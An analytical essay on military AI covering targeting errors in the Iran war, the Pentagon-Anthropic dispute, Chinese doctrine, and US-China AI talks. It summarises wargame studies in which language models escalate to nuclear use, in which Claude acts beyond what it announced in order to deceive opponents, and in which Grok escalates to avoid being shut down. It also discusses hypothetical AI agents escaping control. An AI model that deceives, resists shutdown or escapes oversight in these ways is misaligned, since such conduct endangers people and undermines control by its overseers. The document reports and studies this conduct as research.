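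The figure of 1,000 targets in a day overstates the rush in one respect, because analysts had chosen many of the fixed targets long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the US military has compiled target lists over decades, that its lawyers scrutinise them, and that staff normally recheck each target a day or two before a strike. AI matters more for unknown or moving targets, which staff cannot vet in peacetime.

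The worst known error of the campaign involved a fixed target. On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly blamed an outdated entry in military intelligence records, according to Just Security. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

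Albergotti's sources blame people. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and an internet search would have turned up the school. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a person still made the final decision.

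These accounts can all be true. If the records listed the school as part of a base, Maven could have recommended it without detecting the mistake, and an officer could have approved it without noticing. But automation bias does not explain everything. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If that is right, officials saved time both by trusting a machine's recommendation and by ignoring its warnings.

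According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and expanding the use of AI to verify intelligence. This is sensible, since software could compare every target with a public map, but it also gives a hurried officer one more reason to assume that a person or program has already checked the target.

People working without AI also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and killed all 290 people on board. A fair comparison would cover both whether AI lowers the number of errors per strike and whether it leads commanders to order more strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm. He describes a night raid in Syria in 2019, when Maven correctly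 detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, but people still had to judge who was in it. A commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said all three were farm labourers, but the US military rejected his claim.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for national security work, but its contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to allow all lawful uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that he thought the department's new wording gave almost no protection against either use. He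 thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were too unreliable to run them.

The war began on 28 February, the day after the deadline, while Claude was still part of Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove it within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant that request.

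The Pentagon could have objected to a supplier setting limits even if it did not want machines to make lethal decisions, and Albergotti found no sign that military officials wanted to take people out of the kill chain altogether. But Anthropic's contract was one of the few outside limits on formally delegating those decisions to machines. Hegseth's memorandum requires all new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and American law does not ban autonomous weapons.

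### What does China mean by "intelligentized" war?

Chinese strategists expect AI to become as central to war as computer networks are now, and they call this "intelligentized" war. The government's 2019 defence white paper described such war as on the horizon. The strategists think the side that understands the battlefield and decides first can paralyse the enemy's command. Chinese planners therefore value fast decisions for much the same reason as Hegseth does.

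The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also has its own reason to want machine advice. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its official press has long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software could help such officers a great deal, but they would also be the least able to notice when it was wrong.

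Evidence of what the PLA actually does is much thinner. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers in Xi'an claimed their system, based on a DeepSeek model, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This was a laboratory result, and testing a plan against those scenarios helps only if they resemble real battles.

Chinese experts are aware of such problems. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI for a 2024 report, and found concerns about scarce combat data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and algorithms that nobody could explain. Some experts feared that unreliable AI could cause unintended escalation. That year the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" that directs whole campaigns in computer war games at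 a PLA college in Shijiazhuang. The researchers confine it to the laboratory because the Party does not allow a machine to command real forces.

Outsiders have seen how American commanders use AI at full speed in the war with Iran, but they have no comparable evidence about China. An American planner could easily mistake Chinese doctrine for actual practice and conclude that the PLA has already automated decisions that its generals still make themselves.

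### When the alarm is false

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a machine that answers attacks than for one that watches a rival's laboratories, because attacks are much rarer than breakthroughs. Suppose a real attack is under way in one check in a million. The system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. In a million checks, it will raise about 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

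0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

If the system checks once a minute, a million checks take just under two years, and it raises a false alarm about once a week. The example also makes the system look better than it would in practice, because it assumes a real attack every two years on average, and nuclear attacks are far rarer.

If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 99%. A commander who automates the response to the first report gives up the chance to wait for the second. Two satellites of the same design may not be independent, because they may make the same mistake at the same time.

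The chance that an alarm is real depends as much on the political context as on the sensors. In a grave crisis, officials might reasonably estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attack is under way at any given check. The same single alarm would then have about a 91% chance of being real. A system designed for peacetime odds would be too slow to treat the alarm as real, and one designed for crisis odds would be far too quick to do so in peacetime. The two governments would also be most likely to switch on automatic responses during a crisis, when the security dilemma is at its worst.

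On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported first one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm to his superiors. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

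An engineer could have programmed the system to wait for radar confirmation, but Petrov's judgment that a five-missile attack made no political sense would have been much harder to program. His case is still shaky evidence for human control, because he later described his decision as a 50-50 guess, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

Escalation can also start from correct information. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, includes a wargame set in a future Asia where the United States, China and others used autonomous systems widely. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines may be bad at interpreting signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, an algorithm may classify an enemy ship that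 slows to avoid a clash as an easier target. This was one game with invented technology and human players. Researchers have since had language models play the leaders.

### Why leaders might keep the decision

Leaders usually want more control over their armed forces. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that officers could not use them without authorisation from above. A president who gave a machine the power to start a war would also take the blame for what it did.

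The Cold War also offers evidence on the other side. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system to ensure retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the system they built left the last step to officers in a bunker. Fearing they would respond too slowly, leaders in both countries gave up some control, but to other people rather than to machines.

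Xi has especially strong reasons to keep control of military decisions. Party committees and political officers share command throughout the PLA, whose first principle is that the Party commands the gun. Since 2023 Xi has removed many of his own senior generals, so he seems unlikely to trust a system that even its engineers cannot explain. But distrust of generals could also push him towards software, because it does not form a power base of its own. He might then not learn until a crisis how far the software's actions differed from what he intended.

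AI can also give leaders time. Suppose a president has ten minutes to answer a warning, and his staff need eight to establish what happened. If AI does that work in one minute, he has nine minutes to think instead of two. He could use them to call Beijing, perhaps over the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Whether he gets the nine minutes depends on both sides' choices. In Iran, American commanders used much of the time they saved to attack faster, although their much weaker enemy could not force them to hurry.

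In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb give a deeper reason to expect people to stay involved in decisions. They argue that AI makes it easier to predict, that is, to fill in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. A decision also requires judgement about what matters, such as how many civilian deaths destroying the launcher would justify. As prediction gets easier, an army makes more predictions and needs more judgement to use them. AI therefore works best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics, and worst in strategy, where wars are too rare to provide much data and leaders disagree about what they want.

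Goldfarb and Lindsay make a strong case that armies will need human judgement, but a weaker one that armies will use it. They explain what a sensible organisation would do, but a commander with one minute left may know that a decision needs more thought and still have no time for it. Their argument also points to a weakness that rivals could exploit, since an enemy who knows that American officers rely on a system's predictions can feed that system false data.

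### Who controls nuclear weapons?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the two countries' only joint statement on the question, and it is not binding and has no provision for verification. It also leaves open what AI may do before the decision, such as detecting an attack or drafting the president's options.

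There is no public sign that Trump's government has reaffirmed the 2024 statement. The closest it came was after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor the 2024 statement. Xi had already told Trump in September that AI should remain "always under human control", according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

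Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement because it also applies to conventional war, but it sets a lower standard. "Control" suggests that a person can stop or change a decision, while an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target is "involved". Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, how the understanding would work.

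Trump would give up little by reaffirming the 2024 statement. Congress wrote into the defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. American missile submarines are also very hard to find, so a president who waited to see whether a warning was real could still retaliate.

Xi may soon have less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. China long planned to absorb an attack before answering it, which made false alarms much less dangerous. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the PLA is now building the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive. The report says China's new satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. A long-range missile takes about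 half an hour to cross the Pacific, and one from a nearby submarine takes far less. Xi would still give the order himself, but he would have only minutes to question the information from his computers.

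## How do AI models behave when they play the leaders?

A leader with a few minutes to answer a warning may have little to rely on except a computer's recommendation. Researchers have tested what language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would recommend by putting them in charge of imaginary countries or asking them to advise real ones. The models often threaten force, and in some games they use nuclear weapons. The rules of the games strongly affect how far these results apply to real crises.

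### The early games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models run eight invented nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and the researchers scored each action by its severity. All five models escalated early. But according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, and violent or nuclear escalation was rare. By contrast, Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reposted press article, describes almost all the models as turning crises into shooting wars.

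*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or just name the team's actions. An official setting up an AI adviser could easily treat that choice as a technical detail.

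In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested seven models on foreign-policy scenarios. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that versions of Llama, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen recommended escalation significantly more than the others. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

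### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence*, from King's College London. Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game. When a model made a nuclear threat or attack, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme action, and it told only that model that the change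 was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side chose limited nuclear use or a higher option on the ladder. Two of the higher options are threats rather than attacks, so the share of games with a nuclear attack may be smaller. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy strike. The other two times, accidents turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into attacks on cities.

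No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even a symbolic gesture, in about 650 moves. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which models did 7% of the time. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Claude was the most successful at deceiving its opponents. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which earned it a reputation for honesty. But around the nuclear threshold, in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents did not adjust, even though they could see its recent record. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, so its opponents learned not to trust it.

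### What did deadlines change?

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of these games ended well before the deadline because one side had already won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities.

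In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns and was losing near the end. Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, which it called "controlled", but an accident turned them into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakness, and then lost to a threat against its cities.

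These are small numbers. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that GPT-5.2's six losses included all four open-ended games. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening instructions. One told the players that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Another said defeat would destroy their regime, so "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

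Still, a model that seems restrained in an ordinary test may not be restrained in an emergency. This matters particularly if rivals race to automate their decisions, because the side that responds faster puts the other under a deadline. A government might choose an AI adviser because it was cautious in peacetime, then get very different advice in a crisis.

### Do newer and Chinese models behave the same way?

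Payne's three models have all since had successors, and none of the three was Chinese. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, four of them Chinese, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, put different countries in the leading role and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Both of those models are Chinese, so a model's nationality is a poor guide to its advice.

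Almost all of those answers were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. That includes GPT-5.2, which had chosen limited nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. The results differ partly because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. A 2% chance each turn would add up to about 20% over 11 turns, the average length of those games. Payne's rules and instructions probably explain the rest of the difference.

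The models recommended nuclear threats or attacks most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (10%). In the 2025 benchmark, they had been more willing to recommend escalation to the United States than to China. The two tests offered different options, so neither shows that the models consistently favour one country.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a contest against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83% of runs in every version of the scenario. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. Officials in Beijing would presumably work in Chinese,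 but Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English.

The best available evidence on models from late 2026 is informal. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a post on the author's personal website, describes a scenario in which an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is to destroy it, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and in none of 12 when it led China against the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

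Fitoussi also tested whether models would risk war to stay in charge. After a minor naval incident, all five, including Moonshot's Kimi, chose a diplomatic protest over escalation. He then changed the scenario so that parliament would shut the AI down and replace it with human diplomats if it chose the protest again. Grok, the chatbot Trump reportedly consulted about Venezuela, escalated in 299 of 300 runs. Kimi escalated in two of 120, and the others never did.

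### Would real crises go the same way?

Payne's rules encourage escalation. The more aggressive side gains territory, and deaths don't affect who wins. Threats against cities also count for more once somebody has used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gives a player a reason to use one. A real president might lose a disputed province and still consider avoiding a nuclear war a success.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) removed some of these incentives. Its models led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The models avoided war, and avoided it again when one side had more nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run just a few times, so the results suggest a promising hypothesis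 but don't refute Payne.

A list of options can also make models look less cooperative than they are. Jensen and colleagues usually gave models only two choices, to accept or refuse an arms-control proposal, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. In a small sample, models could also reject both choices. They did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

Another explanation is that models learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the data contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. Thrillers probably add to the imbalance, since quiet diplomacy makes a dull plot. Touchent's experiment gives this explanation some support. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of a strike, although the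 payoffs were the same as in English.

The rules therefore help explain why the models escalated so much in Payne's games, but not why they behaved so differently from one another under the same rules. Training must account for some of the difference. A government can change the instructions it gives a model much more easily than it can find out what the model learned in training.

A model also loses nothing if its country is destroyed in a wargame. Human players are safe too, but they can imagine losing their families. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so Touchent had to present the decision as a board game. Some models may therefore behave more cautiously when the question looks real.

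Other simulations have been calmer. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the opening moves in a crisis over Taiwan were mild. Claude and Gemini, like the human players, chose to send a ship through the Taiwan Strait, while Qwen chose exercises with American allies and proposed a summit.

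### What would an AI adviser pass on?

Leaders are more likely to hand decisions to machines by taking their advice than by formally putting a model in command. Seven of the nine nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that models could still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

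No model in Payne's games made a concession of any kind. If an AI adviser had the same tendency, its list of options might contain a protest, a blockade and an air strike. The president could pick the protest, believing it the mildest course, and never consider a deal. A deal helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when John F. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

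A model's stated reasons may not reveal the tendency. In Fitoussi's scenario, Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued that the strike was proportionate when it led the United States, but that the same strike was hard to justify under the laws of war when it led China. It never mentioned that the enemy's identity had made the difference. An official who read only one of the answers would find a respectable argument, and would discover the problem only by swapping the countries' names and asking again.

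Repeating a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 42% of the crisis prompts, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff could catch much of this by asking repeatedly, changing the names and using several models. These checks cost little money but take time, and a government that feared its rival's speed would be tempted to skip them.

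An AI model's mistake nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026. The resulting report falsely claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that it had circulated across the military during the Iran war. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. The model had supplied a false fact rather than aggressive advice, but either can reach a commander in an ordinary-looking document.

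Leaders do overrule their advisers. Kennedy refused when his generals urged him to bomb Cuba, but he had days to argue with them and knew which of them wanted a war. The experiments show that models can give dangerous advice, but not how often leaders would take it. Jensen and colleagues leave the question of whether a model's tendencies change what people decide to future research, and this is the main gap in the case against AI advisers.

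### Would similar advisers make the two governments easier to predict?

If Washington and Beijing used the same model, each could describe the other's situation to its own copy and see what it recommended. This would help with routine matters, where the answers are fairly stable, but it would be less reliable in a crisis. If the model recommended restraint in 80% of runs and a nuclear threat in 20%, a government that ran its copy five times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing only restraint.

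Similar models would not necessarily keep the peace either, because two copies of an aggressive model can predict each other's behavior well and still fight. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. The two games used different scenarios, so differences between the models may not fully explain the contrast.

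The copies would also work from different instructions, languages and secret intelligence. Two governments using Claude Sonnet 5.5 might get opposite advice about the same kind of strike, and neither would learn this from its own conversations with the model. The copies could share blind spots too. If both underestimated how firmly an opponent acts near a deadline, each government would expect the other to back down, and a second opinion from the same model would confirm the mistake.

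Beijing would probably use Chinese models, some of whose developers have distilled American ones. The two governments' AI advisers might then reason in similar ways but start from different premises. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". An American official who used an American model to predict Chinese advice about Taiwan could therefore be misled by the model's premises about sovereignty, even before it considered military options.

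## What have Trump and Xi agreed, and what have they refused?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up the incident channel. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit what either country builds or how fast.

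### From Beijing to Manhattan

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. The Geneva channel did not continue after Biden left office, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

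Trump and Xi decided in Beijing to try again. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks four months later. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without talks. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is.

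On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Above all, Beijing wanted to revisit chip export controls, but Greer said they were not up for discussion.

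Bessent and He are close counterparts, which fixes part of the Geneva problem, and both are senior enough to reach their leaders quickly. But they mainly handle economic policy, so AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs and soybeans, and a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could end the AI talks too. China suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The AI talks have held up better so far. Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump.

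### The call to slow down

Leaders of American AI laboratories wanted much more than an alert system. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", with support from the heads of rival companies. They needed Trump's help because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. Trump would have needed Xi's help, because Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would have to include laboratories in several countries.

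Kartashov (2026), writing in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, presents a series of earlier cyberattacks as background to the agreement on the incident channel. American AI models reportedly attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and their developers took a long time to find out. The newspaper has an interest in making American technology look out of control, so this is weak evidence of how serious the attacks were. If the account is roughly right, they were the kind of incident Bessent had proposed to report.

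Trump rejected new limits on AI before his summit with Xi. On 24 September he posted that AI would be a big topic there, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His reason, as usual, was that unrestricted development keeps the United States ahead.

Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he, unlike Trump, was somewhat open to setting boundaries. That may be right, but he proposed none in the quoted remarks. A leader can insist that people control AI and still want his companies to build it as fast as possible. Trump's description of the Chinese position was self-serving, but it may have been more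 accurate than the contrast between the two speeches suggests.

Neither leader had much reason to make the first offer. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported a week before the summit that each country saw the other as the problem. If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up more easily, but if both slowed down, China might remain permanently second. Under Amodei's proposal, Trump would risk a lead that he regards as the point of the policy, in exchange for restraint that Xi had not offered.

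### One agreement in two versions

Late on 25 September, the White House announced both the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. Earlier on 25 September, before the fact sheet came out, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and urged the two governments to talk regularly.

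| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions obviously differ in what they call the technology, but the wording is otherwise so similar that the negotiators presumably worked from a shared draft. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government didn't use the term in its own version and still hadn't adopted it by November, when *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued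 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Guangming Online, 2026) described Xi talking about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence" in the same meeting. Either Xi agreed only to put up with Trump's term, or the White House overstated what he had agreed to.

The dispute over the name matters mainly because a Chinese official who took "super intelligence" literally could conclude that the channel was for some future emergency and did not cover an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a bank.

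Translation causes a second problem. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the English account of the Shenzhen meeting on the Chinese government's website, Xi wants to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Guangming Online's version of the same sentence has "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for problems with AI systems that misbehave and "security" for problems with people who attack those systems or use them to attack others. American officials worried about hackers and Chinese officials worried about runaway models could therefore agree to discuss *anquan* but prepare to discuss different problems.

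### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

The September agreement left out nearly all the working details. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's proposal in Manhattan had set national security as the threshold, but the published versions mention only "incidents". In November, Bessent spoke of prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's models. He gave no date for the channel to start, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would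 happen after an alert.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a more precise agreement in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Those events were fairly easy to recognise, but an AI incident may look like a software fault for days, or like an ordinary cyberattack by a foreign government.

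The false AI-generated report that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship shows how hard it would be to define which incidents to report. The episode was clearly a national security event that directly involved China. But officials caught the error in time, and reporting it would have meant telling Beijing that American forces had nearly boarded its ship by mistake. Including near misses would require each government to volunteer embarrassing secrets to its main rival, but limiting the channel to harm that has already happened would leave out what are often the best sources of lessons.

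Warnings could also be slow. Suppose a laboratory takes two days to notice that one of its agents is attacking foreign computers and another day to tell Washington, and officials then spend six hours deciding whether to warn Beijing. A better phone line would barely shorten that delay of more than three days, because the call itself might take only a minute. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China's rules for serious cybersecurity incidents generally give operators between one and four hours. If companies obey the rules, Beijing may therefore hear about Chinese incidents sooner than Washington hears about American ones.

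An emergency line helps only if someone answers it. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats could not reach the right Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The telephone lines worked both times, but Chinese officials may have wanted to settle on a position before they spoke, which is understandable but defeats the purpose of an emergency line. The September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, and that may matter more than the AI channel if an incident involves ships or aircraft.

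Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, popularly called the "red telephone". The hotline, set up in 1963, used teletype machines because its designers thought written messages would give leaders time to think and translators fewer chances to make mistakes. An AI channel might also need to give leaders time to think, while letting engineers exchange technical information much faster, such as the addresses of attacking machines or signs that a particular model is at work.

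Even a quick and accurate warning may not persuade the other government. If an American AI agent escaped human control and attacked Chinese power companies, Washington would want to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, but it would say the same if it had. The warning would be believable only if Washington also offered something it was reluctant to give, such as help in shutting down the agent or the agent's logs, which might reveal how the model worked. The channel would be most useful if officials agreed in advance what evidence should accompany a warning.

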